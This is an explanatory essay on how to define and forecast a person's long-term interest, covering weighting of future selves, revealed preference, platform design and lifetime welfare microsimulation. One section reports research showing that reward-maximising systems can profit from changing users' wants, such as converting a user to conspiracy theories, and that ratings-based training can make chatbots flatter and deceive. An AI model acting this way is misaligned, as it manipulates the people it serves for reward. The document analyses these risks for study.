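The program could also ask what the person would like to want. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness and sees no value in frivolity, but would like to value frivolity a little more. He therefore has a reason to spend time with his friend Gail, who strikes the balance he admires. This helps as long as these *higher-order* wants stay the same, but they often change along with ordinary wants. Someone may be glad to prefer a life without children now, and be just as glad to prefer parenthood after having a child. The program then faces the same conflict between higher-order wants. Asking a fully informed adviser has a similar problem, because the advice may depend on the adviser's age.

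### Weight the selves

Pettigrew prefers to treat a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The self who makes a decision is like a chief executive acting for the whole company. It uses its own current beliefs, because all the selves aim to believe what is true and so none can complain if it relies on the best evidence it has. But it averages the wants of all the selves, because a later self can complain if it uses only its own.

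The value of option a is then

Σ P(s, if a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)], summed over every outcome s.

Each outcome s includes what the person will come to want. P is the present self's estimate of how likely that outcome is if the person chooses option a, Uᵢ(s) is how much self i values the outcome, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1 and may differ between outcomes.

In the training course example, a single later self can represent the person in years 3 to 20. That self's scoring gets weight p, and the present self's scoring gets 1 − p. The course's lead over the job is then 3.4p − 3.8 × (1 − p) = 7.2p − 3.8, which is positive only if p is above about 53 per cent.

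The comparison should include the part-time course too. Suppose the present self would also score that course's later years at 5.9 instead of 6.2. The course's lead over the job is then 4.8p − 2.4. The person should keep the job if p is below 50 per cent, study part-time if it is between 50 and 58 per cent, and study full-time if it is higher.

This weight is separate from the probability that the person's wants will change. If there is a three in four chance that they will come to love the work, and they would otherwise keep scoring the new job at 5.9, the full-time course beats the job only if p is above about 70 per cent.

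#### How much weight should a later self get?

Like Parfit, Pettigrew would let the present self give less weight to selves with which it has weaker psychological links. A past self can also get more weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Any self gets more weight the closer its values are to the present self's, counting only the values that bear on the decision.

He applies this to Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. In his figures, all her selves value the conservation career at 6. Her past and present selves value the police career at 2, but police training would change her values, and her future self would then value it at 18. With weight p on that future self, the police career scores 2 + 16p, which is more than 6 if p is above a quarter.

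Giving all selves equal weight can imply that someone should learn to accept oppression. Suppose they can either work for a less oppressive society, which their past, present and future selves would all value at 4, or learn to accept the present one, which their past and present selves value at 2. With equal weights, working for change scores 4 and acceptance scores (2 + 2 + k) ÷ 3, where k is the value their converted self would give it. If k is above 8, acceptance scores higher, a conclusion Pettigrew calls intolerable. Giving less weight to selves with distant values addresses both this case and milder ones in which someone merely sells out. Giving no weight to a self who has come to value oppression would not cover the milder cases.

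Pettigrew's weights also keep extreme later selves from controlling the decision, because a future self's values count for less the more extreme they are. Another of his characters, Fernando, wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that once he retires, he will prefer to leave it to his children. If the weights depended only on time, a future Fernando who hated charity enough would always decide the outcome.

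The same feature gives the wrong result for adaptive preferences. Suppose the woman who was kept out of school is now offered a place. Her present self, who expects little, scores her current life at 6 and an educated life at 5, while her educated self would score the educated life at 9. The rule favors education only if her educated self gets more than a quarter of the weight. But that self gets less weight the more education would change her values, so the rule preserves the low expectations that deprivation gave her.

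The weights change with the date of the calculation, as Parfit's discount for weaker links does. That may be acceptable in a theory of rational decisions, which is Pettigrew's aim, but it is awkward in a definition of long-term interest. Instead of choosing a weight, a program can show the user the tipping points of 50 and 58 per cent and describe the person the user is likely to become.

### When the program can change the wants

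So far the program has only had to forecast how the course would change the person's wants, but its advice can change them too. Suppose a program's reward rises with its user's satisfaction. Helping the user retrain would take two hard years and then add 0.3 points a year. Persuading them that ambition is a mistake might raise their rating of their present job from 6.0 to 6.5 within a month. The program would get more reward by lowering the user's expectations. This could happen without its designers intending it, because training can reinforce any behaviour that raises the reward.

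Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start with a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which a system acts step by step and one fixed function gives each step a reward. They then add the person's cognitive state, θ (theta), which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

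In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At first he doesn't want to see any, and he scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. After three exposures the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. A system that maximizes this total will therefore convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead.

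No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, so someone has to decide which function counts. The scores alone aren't enough to decide this. If the system were introducing Bob to classical music, its influence might look welcome even with the same scores.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give the system. Several fail in the case of Derek, adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if the system encouraged him to become one, he would hate it.

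| Objective | Which wants judge the outcome | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Keeps Derek a poet, and stops people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | Still pushes Derek into poetry, and can't credit improvements in what he wants |
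| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those at the current step, with no planning ahead | Serves clickbait that users later resent |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks as correct | Someone has to pick it, and it can still make Derek miserable |
| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could have, each of which must find the system at least as good as no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

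Real-time reward is close to Hare's rule, and initial reward is the rule of using present wants. ParetoUD resembles a strict version of counting only stable wants, since every possible self has a veto. None of the eight is a weighted average like Pettigrew's, but averaging would not solve the problem. If the converted Bob's scoring gets weight p, each exposure counts as 100p − 100 × (1 − p) = 200p − 100, so the system converts him whenever p is above one half.

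Some existing systems are trained on objectives like those in the table. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Chatbots often learn from people who compare answers after reading them. This resembles final reward, because an answer can win by persuading or flattering the reader. Carroll and colleagues suggest this helps explain why chatbots flatter and sometimes deceive.

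Carroll and colleagues use small, invented examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. They also assume that the designers know every reward function and how it changes. In practice designers would have to estimate these, which is harder. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

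#### Would looking further ahead help?

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people's immediate satisfaction with a chatbot is a poor guide to their long-term well-being. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise, and research in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. A user may rate each conversation highly while becoming less skilled or more isolated. Denton and colleagues therefore want developers to train AI systems for long-term well-being.

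A longer horizon would help with harms that users eventually notice. If clickbait makes people distrust a website, a system that plans a year ahead has reason to avoid it. But if the system still earns its reward from satisfied wants, a longer horizon can also increase the reward it gets from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible sets of wants and can't go back after the change. If the average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead. This is because any loss of reward from changing the person is temporary, while the system keeps gaining from having someone easier to please.

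A program that advises the 30-year-old could reduce this danger by estimating what people come to want after the course when no program has tried to influence them. It would use 6.3 only if former students in that group reported it, and its reward would not rise when its advice changed the user's standards. This safeguard is limited because it also gives the program no credit for helping someone raise low expectations. It will also become harder to apply as more people use such programs, since fewer former students will have chosen without one.

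## Judge what choices and ratings reveal about a person's interests

A program that estimates what people come to want after a course can get evidence most easily from their behaviour. If someone takes an apple when they could have had an orange, an observer may conclude that they prefer the apple. Economists call this *revealed preference*, and some also treat people's choices as a measure of their welfare.

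People make choices all day, so data are plentiful without surveys. The observer also doesn't have to decide what makes a life good, because each person's own choices supply the standard. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers, without having to define a good route, used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

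### One choice, several explanations

Choosing a career is harder to interpret than choosing a road. Suppose the 30-year-old turns down the training course. Earlier figures give three possible explanations:

| Explanation | The course's lead over the job, as the person sees it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| They value free evenings more than the new job | −3.8 | Nothing; they have chosen what they want |
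| They think they have a one in ten chance of success | −1.46 | The real success rate |
| They want to apply, but put it off every day | +3.4 | A deadline |

The choice is the same in each case, but the advice should be different.

Many explanations can fit the same choices because choices supply fewer numbers than an explanation needs. Suppose someone moves between two situations and has two possible actions in each. Their behaviour supplies two numbers, which are how often they take the first action in each situation. An explanation needs nine: four for how good each action is in each situation, four for where the person thinks each action will lead, and one for how much they discount the future.

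Choices may not separate a person's short-term interests from their long-term ones. Suppose the person enrols because the course is worth 3.4 to them in total. They may dislike studying (−2.0) and love the new job (+5.4), or they may enjoy studying (+3.4) and find the new job no better than the old one. To tell these cases apart, an observer would have to see what the person does when circumstances change. If the course no longer led to the new job, the person would enrol only if they enjoyed studying. Rawat and Rust describe a family of such cases, in which moving value from one stage to another does not change the predicted behaviour until the environment changes.

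Extra assumptions or better data can narrow down the explanations:

- Assume that the person's beliefs are accurate. Their wants then have to explain the rest, but a program that assumed this would misread the pessimist in the table.
- Fix the value of one action. Researchers who studied readers of serialised stories set the value of giving up on the story at zero and measured everything else against it. If the fixed value is wrong, a model can fit every choice perfectly and still get the person's wants wrong.
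- Observe the person in two sufficiently different environments.
- Observe decisions made under uncertainty, which *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows are more informative. For example, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20 per cent treats getting wet as four times as bad as carrying the umbrella for nothing, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If every forecast were 0 or 100 per cent, their choices would fit almost any ratio.

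Whether the person is still learning also matters. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), watching a learner generally reveals only their preferred action in each situation, unless one assumes more about how they learn. For example, if a new commuter tries every option and settles on the train, their choices don't show whether they find the bus almost as good or miserable. A program would need to know this if the trains stopped running.

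### Even complete observation is not enough

Most of these methods assume that people choose well by their own standards, apart from random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without that assumption. They explain a person's behaviour using a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, including their biases and mistakes.

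An observer sees only a person's actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

Scientists with too many explanations usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can state an explanation. By this measure, three absurd explanations do very well:

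| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They would act this way whatever they wanted |
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what they do | As badly as possible |

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. These three contain little else, so hardly any explanation can be shorter. A realistic explanation, such as "they want to retrain but dread filling in forms", must also specify how strong the dread is and when it overrides the wish to retrain. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are therefore longer, but they don't prove it, because nobody has precisely defined a realistic explanation.

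They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, simplicity can't distinguish an explanation of a person's behaviour from its opposite. For example, one program might describe someone who wants to retrain and is fairly good at getting what they want. Reversing both the wants and how the person acts on them produces a program that describes someone who wants to avoid retraining and is bad at avoiding it. The two programs are almost the same length and predict the same behaviour.

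More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a related proof about personal records. Suppose someone's diaries, messages and purchases would look the same whether retraining or staying was better for them. A program that recommends retraining with probability x is right with probability x if retraining is better, and with probability at most 1 − x if staying is better. So in at least one of the two cases it is wrong at least half the time, however long the records are.

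People can still judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A system can't learn these from observation alone, so a programmer has to build some in.

One such assumption is that people's considered statements about their aims are usually true. Without it, a statement is just more behaviour to explain, and a person who says "I want to retrain" could be someone who always says the opposite of what they want.

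A programmer could also assume that how people reach a decision is evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with strong cards who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and think she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but if she decided by working out the odds from the cards, she probably wants the money. A program given the 30-year-old's reasons for refusing the course has evidence of this kind, which it could not get from the refusal alone.

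### A doughnut shop on the way to the café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how to build assumptions about mistakes into a program. It uses a form of *inverse planning*. The programmer first writes a model of how a person with given tastes, beliefs and biases would act. The program then infers from what someone did which tastes, beliefs and biases would make those actions likely.

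In their main example, Alice lives near a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route to the café but goes into the doughnut branch on the way. This seems odd whichever place she prefers, because the other branch was nearer if she wanted a doughnut, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the café.

Temptation can explain it. Suppose Alice values a doughnut at 10 and the café at 20, and discounts both hyperbolically, with each step of the route counting as one period of delay.

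| Option | Value when she sets out | Value at the door of the second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut branch | 10 ÷ 5 = 2.0 | Already behind her |
| Second doughnut branch | 10 ÷ 6 = 1.7 | 10 ÷ 1 = 10.0 |
| Café | 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 | 20 ÷ 3 = 6.7 |

She sets out for the café because it looks best from home, and she doesn't foresee that the doughnuts will look better from the shop door. With these distances, her route shows that the café is worth between 16 and 30 to her. She would have gone straight to the nearer branch if the café were worth less than 16, and walked past the second one if it were worth more than 30.

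Beth has the same tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the second branch. If that route is 8 steps long, the café is worth 20 ÷ 9 = 2.2 to her when she sets out, which is still more than the nearer doughnuts are worth. An observer who assumed that people always choose sensibly might conclude that she likes long walks.

The program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error. It calculates how likely each combination was to produce the observed route, and adjusts that combination's probability accordingly. After the person chose doughnuts on two of three trips, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café.

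Both figures are close to even odds, so they are weak evidence that the person prefers the café. They are better evidence that an observer can't infer preferences just by counting choices. The comparison with human judges can't show that the program is right, because the judges and the programmers may share normative assumptions, such as that what matters to Alice is the café's undiscounted value rather than its value to her when she is at the doughnut shop's door.

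Alice's route also has explanations other than temptation. She may not have known that the nearer branch was open, or she may like the second one better. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain her route without telling them what she knew, both explanations scored higher than temptation.

### How more use can mean less welfare

A party guest who has just eaten most of a bowl of crisps may hope the host will take the bowl away, but the host may see that it is empty and conclude that the guests want more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to explain how an online platform can make its users worse off even if it is trying to help them.

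In their model, each user has an impulsive system and a reflective system. The platform shows one item after another, such as a series of short videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive system, the user automatically goes on to the next. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to continue. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system, while it is still interested.
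- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective system is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The reflective system wants 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive system keeps the user there for another p ÷ (1 − p) items on average. Each of these wastes time worth W. The expected welfare from a visit is therefore

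(v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p),

and the expected number of items viewed is

1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p).

The second term lowers welfare but increases viewing. If v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, the user wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Welfare from a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | The user stays away; a visit would bring −4 |

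If a platform tested increasingly moreish content, visits would get longer until the user suddenly stopped using the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that gets the most viewing gives the user no welfare gain.

Longer visits can also mean that the user is better off. If the platform made its content interesting for longer, so that the reflective system wanted 15 items instead of 10, the user would also view 15 items but gain 7.5. The platform can't distinguish this case from the 15-item row in the table by visit length.

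Moreish content can be good for the user, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 to 1.7 when p is 0.5. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6, even though the user views one item more than they want. If v keeps rising at the same rate, welfare peaks when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is about 0.9, while viewing keeps increasing. A platform that banned all moreish content would therefore also be making a mistake.

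The model makes the normative assumption that the reflective system's preferences are the user's real ones. It also assumes that users can predict how much they will gain from a visit and stay away when they expect a loss. This is optimistic, because a user who underestimates p in the last row would visit and lose 4. The model can't establish how common any of this is, but Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media did not become less happy, and some seemed happier.

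### AI assistants that learn from immediate ratings

Many AI assistants learn partly from raters who choose between replies. This works well when raters can judge the result immediately, as with a clear explanation or code that runs. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it works badly for advice on relationships, habits and difficult decisions, because what people want to hear may not be what serves them best.

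Suppose the 30-year-old has finished the first year of the course and, after a bad week, tells an assistant that they want to quit. One reply agrees that the course sounds awful. Another asks what went wrong and reminds them why they enrolled. A rater may well prefer the first, since it is kinder and the rater never learns what happened next. Finishing would bring −1.0 + 5.4 = +4.4 WELLBYs compared with going back to the old job at once. If the second reply makes finishing 5 percentage points more likely, it is worth 0.05 × 4.4 = 0.22 WELLBYs, but the rating does not reflect this benefit.

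Anderson and colleagues add that companies have commercial reasons to favour pleasant, frequent conversations. Even a company that wanted to reward later welfare would face a *credit-assignment problem*. If a user has 50 conversations in a month and then reports feeling better, it is hard to know which ones helped, or whether any did.

This is an argument about what training encourages. The measured effects of using AI are a separate matter, and Anderson and colleagues cite three findings:

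- A 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues found that models endorse questionable views of a situation far more often than people do. This measures the models' replies, not their users' welfare.
- A 2026 study, also by Cheng and colleagues, found that flattering models made users more dependent on them. This concerns users, but dependence is not the same thing as low welfare.
- A 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily took personal advice from AI, but their well-being did not improve.

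The third result is the most relevant to a person's interests, and it is null. It doesn't show that the advice did harm, but it counts against treating people's willingness to follow advice as proof that the advice is good for them, as revealed preference would suggest.

These findings give the direction of an effect but not its size, so a programmer can't use them to fill in a welfare path. The more people took part in a trial, the smaller the effects a null result can rule out. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 × (s ÷ d)² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d points, where s is the standard deviation of people's ratings. If s is 2 points on the life-satisfaction scale, detecting a difference of 0.3 points takes about 700 people in each group, and detecting 0.1 takes about 6,400. A trial could easily miss an effect of 0.1 points,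 which would add up to 2 WELLBYs over 20 years.

Denton and colleagues report that AI companions can reduce loneliness and improve the long-term well-being of people who already have moderate social networks, but they also cite evidence that the companions can make users emotionally dependent. Newspapers have described users whose delusions grew over weeks of encouraging conversations, some of whom had to go to hospital. These cases show that serious harm can occur alongside such conversations, but not how often it does, or what would have happened to these people without an assistant.

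None of this evidence isolates the effect of immediate ratings. Denton and colleagues say that the behaviour that current training encourages is not the only cause of the risks they describe. A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two assistants, identical except that one was trained on immediate ratings and the other on later outcomes, and compare the users' welfare months later.

### When should a program overrule a choice?

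Armstrong and Mindermann point out a problem with having a program stop people from making mistaken choices. A machine that tried only to satisfy a person's real preferences would take control away from them whenever they acted irrationally, which everyone sometimes does.

The program can also be mistaken. Suppose it estimates a 59 per cent chance that Alice prefers the café, and it can lock the door of the doughnut shop. Locking the door gains her 1 point if the program is right and loses her 1 if it is wrong, so the expected gain is 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18. But being locked out is unpleasant in itself, and on many theories freedom is part of a good life. If the unpleasantness and the lost freedom together count for more than 0.18, the program should leave the door unlocked, even though it is probably right about her tastes.

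We have good reason to doubt a program's judgement of what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people from different cultures explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions affects how people describe their own values. If a program adopts one group's standard of rationality, it will repeat that group's errors for every user, whereas a friend with odd ideas about a good career misleads only a few people.

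In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) warn of the related danger of *paternalism*, which is interfering with people's choices for their own good. They worry about systems that steer everyone towards hidden values and present the steering as kindness. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users ask a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. Heavy-handed guidance may also fail to achieve its aim, because people often resist it.

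But a program can't avoid the issue by doing whatever the user asks. A website that plays the next video automatically already favors the impulsive system. If the user has asked for help resisting an impulse, doing nothing also fails them.

Consent is therefore a better test than non-interference. It works best when the interference is mild, the person asked for it recently, and they can easily cancel it. The case for interfering is weaker if the request is old, since what the person wants may have changed.

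### Better evidence than clicks

There are several ways to find out whether what people do matches what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues suggest most of the following:

| Remedy | What it adds | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction surveys | A check on whether longer use goes with greater satisfaction | Few people answer, and they may answer too soon |
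| Delayed ratings | Regret and progress, weeks later | It is hard to tell what caused the change, and the system may have altered the user's standards |
| Stated goals | A standard for interpreting choices | People may state goals that they think they ought to have |
| Number of visits | A sign that people are staying away | People also leave for other reasons |
| Suggested breaks | A chance for the reflective system to decide | They interrupt people who are enjoying themselves |
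| User-set limits | The user's own view of how much is enough | The limit may be too strict, or out of date |

Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but a small survey can be enough for a platform to learn when longer use is associated with greater satisfaction. It can then rely on behavioural data in those cases. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to resist, and some users would welcome help stopping.

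A platform can also ask people how long they wanted to stay. In the numerical example, someone who wanted to view 10 items but viewed 14 saw 4 unwanted items. Setting p ÷ (1 − p) equal to 4 gives p = 0.8, so the platform can estimate moreishness without observing the impulsive system directly. The platform should not aim only to minimise unwanted use, because unwanted use is zero when nobody visits, and in the example where moreish content was also more enjoyable, the best result included one unwanted item.

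Breaks and limits help users and also provide evidence about their interests. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, the impulsive system was probably keeping them there. If more users start setting limits after the platform changes its content, the change has probably increased viewing but reduced their welfare. Limits that users set for themselves also raise fewer worries about paternalism than limits set by the platform.

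Anderson and colleagues propose giving an assistant an optional mode that aims at the user's long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to give its reasons when it disagrees, and the user could overrule it.

The 30-year-old might choose the coach on the first day of the course, state the goal of finishing, and ask the assistant to suggest a two-day wait if they ever want to quit. When the bad week comes, the assistant reminds them of the goal and suggests the wait. If they still want to quit two days later, it helps them quit. Their answer after the wait is better evidence than their first, because it is less likely to reflect a passing mood. A rating six months later would be better still, but it would come too late to help this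 student and would mainly improve the advice to the next one.

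## Build models that predict welfare

We can't use a definition of interest to advise anyone until we have welfare scores. The scores in the training-course example are invented. For a real applicant, a program would have to forecast welfare both if they enrol and if they stay in their old job, and at most one of those futures will happen. If the 30-year-old enrols, nobody will learn how satisfied they would have been at 45 in the old job.

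This makes a claim about interests harder to check than a weather forecast. Suppose the program predicts 6.3 with the course and 6.0 without it, and the person enrols and reports 6.3 every year. The prediction for the course was right, but if they would have reported 6.5 in their old job, enrolling left them 0.2 points worse off each year.

Researchers can get around this problem for groups. If 1,000 people apply for 500 places on a course and the college draws lots, the outcomes of those who lose the draw show roughly what would have happened to the winners without the course. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the course's effect. The effect on any one person may differ from this average, and the college would have to wait 20 years to observe the whole path.

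### What a model needs

To fill in both welfare paths before the person decides, a model needs several kinds of information:

- Starting conditions, such as the person's age, health, skills, income and family.
- The causal effect of each option. People who retrain may be more ambitious than people who don't, so their later success may owe little to the course.
- Links between different parts of life. Illness can reduce income, low income can strain a marriage, and a divorce can make someone ill.
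- The chance of dying in each year, under each option.
- A rule that turns the resulting health, income and relationships into welfare.

A *microsimulation* is a computer model that combines these for many individuals. It advances each simulated person one step at a time, usually a year, and uses estimated probabilities and random numbers to determine what happens to them. Researchers can run the same people through the model with and without a policy and compare each person's two futures.

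### LifeSim: 100,000 simulated lives

*LifeSim* (Skarda, Asaria and Cookson, 2021) is a microsimulation of 100,000 English children born in 2000–01, from birth to death. Its starting data come from children drawn at random, with repeats, from the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows children born in the UK around 2000.

Up to age 18, the model mostly copies what the survey recorded, such as parents' income, the child's test scores and behaviour problems reported by parents. The survey had reached only age 14 when the model was built, so the model uses the age-14 answers up to age 18. It calculates a few childhood outcomes. For example, a child who scores at least 5 out of 10 for behaviour problems, and at least 2 out of 10 for how much the problems affect the child's life, has a 61 per cent chance of conduct disorder (persistent, serious bad behaviour). The model draws a random number between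 0 and 1, and the child has the disorder if the number is below 0.61.

From 19, linked equations take over. Their general form is

outcomes this year = f(outcomes last year, other outcomes this year, skills at 18, circumstances at birth, chance).

The outcomes include employment, earnings, savings, prison, smoking, depression, heart disease and death. Many equations start from the national average for people of the same age and sex, then adjust it for the individual. In simplified form, the risk of death is

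average risk × [1 + β × (D − average D)],

where D is 1 if the person has heart disease and 0 if not, and β is the proportional increase in risk that the disease causes.

Suppose the average risk is 1 per cent, 5 per cent of people have heart disease, and β is 2. Someone with the disease has a risk of 1% × (1 + 2 × 0.95) = 2.9 per cent, and someone without it has a risk of 1% × (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.9 per cent. The average across the population is still 1 per cent. If the model didn't subtract the average of D, it would count deaths from heart disease twice, because the national death rate already includes them.

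Other equations start from last year's level. One of the simplified examples that Skarda and colleagues give is

change in earnings = usual change at that age + β × change in depression.

If pay usually rises by £500 a year and depression lowers it by £2,000, a person's pay falls by £1,500 in the year they become depressed. If they stay depressed, their pay rises by £500 the next year from that lower level.

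Through these links, one misfortune can lead to others. Poverty multiplies the odds of depression by 1.24, which would raise a 7 per cent risk to about 8.5 per cent. Depression multiplies the odds of smoking by 2.7, and smoking doubles the odds of heart disease. Depression also slightly raises the chance of prison. Prisoners earn nothing, which can push them into poverty and raise their risk of depression again.

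The averages come from official statistics and surveys, such as death rates for 2011 and full-time pay for 2015. The sizes of the effects come from published studies, many of them on people born decades earlier.

#### From outcomes to good years

LifeSim measures welfare in good years, which combine health and consumption as described earlier. The researchers set minimal consumption at £1,000 a year, standard consumption at £24,000 and the elasticity at 1.26. With these settings, a year in full health counts as about 0.85 good years if the person consumes £12,000, and about 1.13 if they consume £48,000. Halving consumption therefore lowers welfare by more than doubling it raises welfare, which is one reason to simulate individuals instead of average incomes.

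The simulated people live 78.8 years on average, which amounts to 65.7 good years. Skarda and colleagues also ranked the children by how well off one would expect them to be, given their early circumstances. The top fifth get 69.6 good years and the bottom fifth get 59.8. This gap of 9.8 years shrinks to 2.4 if one counts only health, so most of it comes from consumption.

#### Does the model match real lives?

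Nobody born in 2000 has reached old age, so Skarda and colleagues compared the simulated adults with participants in the 1970 British Cohort Study, who were born 30 years earlier.

| Outcome | LifeSim, born 2000–01 | Cohort study, born 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a degree at 26 | 39% | 25% |
| Smokes at 26 | 6% | 27% |
| Employed at 42 | 95% | 97% |
| Average earnings at 42 | £29,327 | £22,107 |
| Depression at 46 | 6% | 14% |

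They attribute the gaps in education, smoking and earnings to real differences between the generations. That is plausible, but it makes the test easy to pass, because a mismatch can be attributed to social change rather than error in the model. They don't explain the gap in depression, which matters more for welfare than some of the other gaps.

A comparison with a survey from around 2015 avoids the generation problem. The model reproduces the typical earnings of men and women at each age, but not the very high pay of a small number of people. Its results also match the official statistics closely, but this is weak evidence because the researchers used those statistics to set the equations.

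All these tests compare groups, so a model could pass them even if it predicted the right number of heart attacks but for the wrong people. It could also match today's averages and still mispredict the effects of a new policy.

The researchers ran the simulation 100 times with different random numbers, and the average number of good years barely changed (the standard error was 0.03), so simulating 100,000 people is enough to average out chance. The average could still be off by more than 0.03 years, because all 100 runs used the same estimated effects, and an error in one of those would affect every run.

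Skarda and colleagues think the most important limitation may be the assumption that causes keep working as they did in the past. Their estimate of how much a degree raises pay comes from people born in 1970. Far more people now have degrees, so a degree may do less to make a job applicant stand out.

LifeSim would need new equations before it could be used to advise the 30-year-old. It determines at age 19 whether someone gets a degree, keeps their skills fixed from age 18, and leaves out marriage, divorce and friendship. These simplifications may be acceptable in a model for childhood policy, but the training course works mainly by changing skills and jobs after 30.

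### A programme for parents of five-year-olds

The same researchers then used the model to estimate the lifetime effects of Incredible Years, a programme that trains parents of young children at risk of conduct disorder (Skarda, Asaria and Cookson, 2022, *Evaluating childhood policy impacts on lifetime health, wellbeing and inequality*). In their simulation, 9,228 of the 100,000 children had behaviour scores high enough at age 5 for their parents to qualify.

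The researchers took the short-term effect from a review of randomised trials, which found a fall of 0.46 standard deviations in behaviour problems, or 0.70 points on the 0–10 scale. They assumed that this improvement would last for the rest of childhood, but the programme's effect on conduct disorder still shrank. It lowered the share of these children with the disorder by 16 percentage points at age 5 but by only 5 points at 18, because many of them would have improved without it. A programme's benefit can therefore shrink even if the people it helped keep their gains.

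Over a whole life, the average child in the programme gained £287 of consumption a year and 0.69 good years. The gains were very uneven:

| Good years gained | Share of children |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 84.4% |
| 1 to 5 | 11.9% |
| 5 to 10 | 2.7% |
| 10 or more | 1.2% |

The children who gained at least five years made up less than 4 per cent of the group but received more than a third of the total benefit. For these children, the programme typically prevented several problems together, such as prison, unemployment and early illness. Most parents should therefore expect a small gain for their child, with a slight chance of a very large one, rather than a gain of 0.69 good years.

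The training costs about £2,200 per child and saves public services and the tax system an estimated £19,457 over the child's life. It pays for itself within 10 to 15 years. When the researchers assumed that 65 per cent of the effect would disappear after the first year, the payback time rose to 45 years. They consider this unlikely, since 65 per cent was the largest fade-out in a review of 40 trials and the average was small. But the test shows that a lifetime estimate can depend heavily on how long the effect lasts, which a short trial doesn't measure.

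They also looked for the children who would benefit most. Limiting the training to poor families whose children had severe behaviour problems raised the gain to 1.27 good years per child. Limiting it further to families where a parent had a degree raised the gain to 5.45 good years and cut the cost of a good year from £3,212 to £407.

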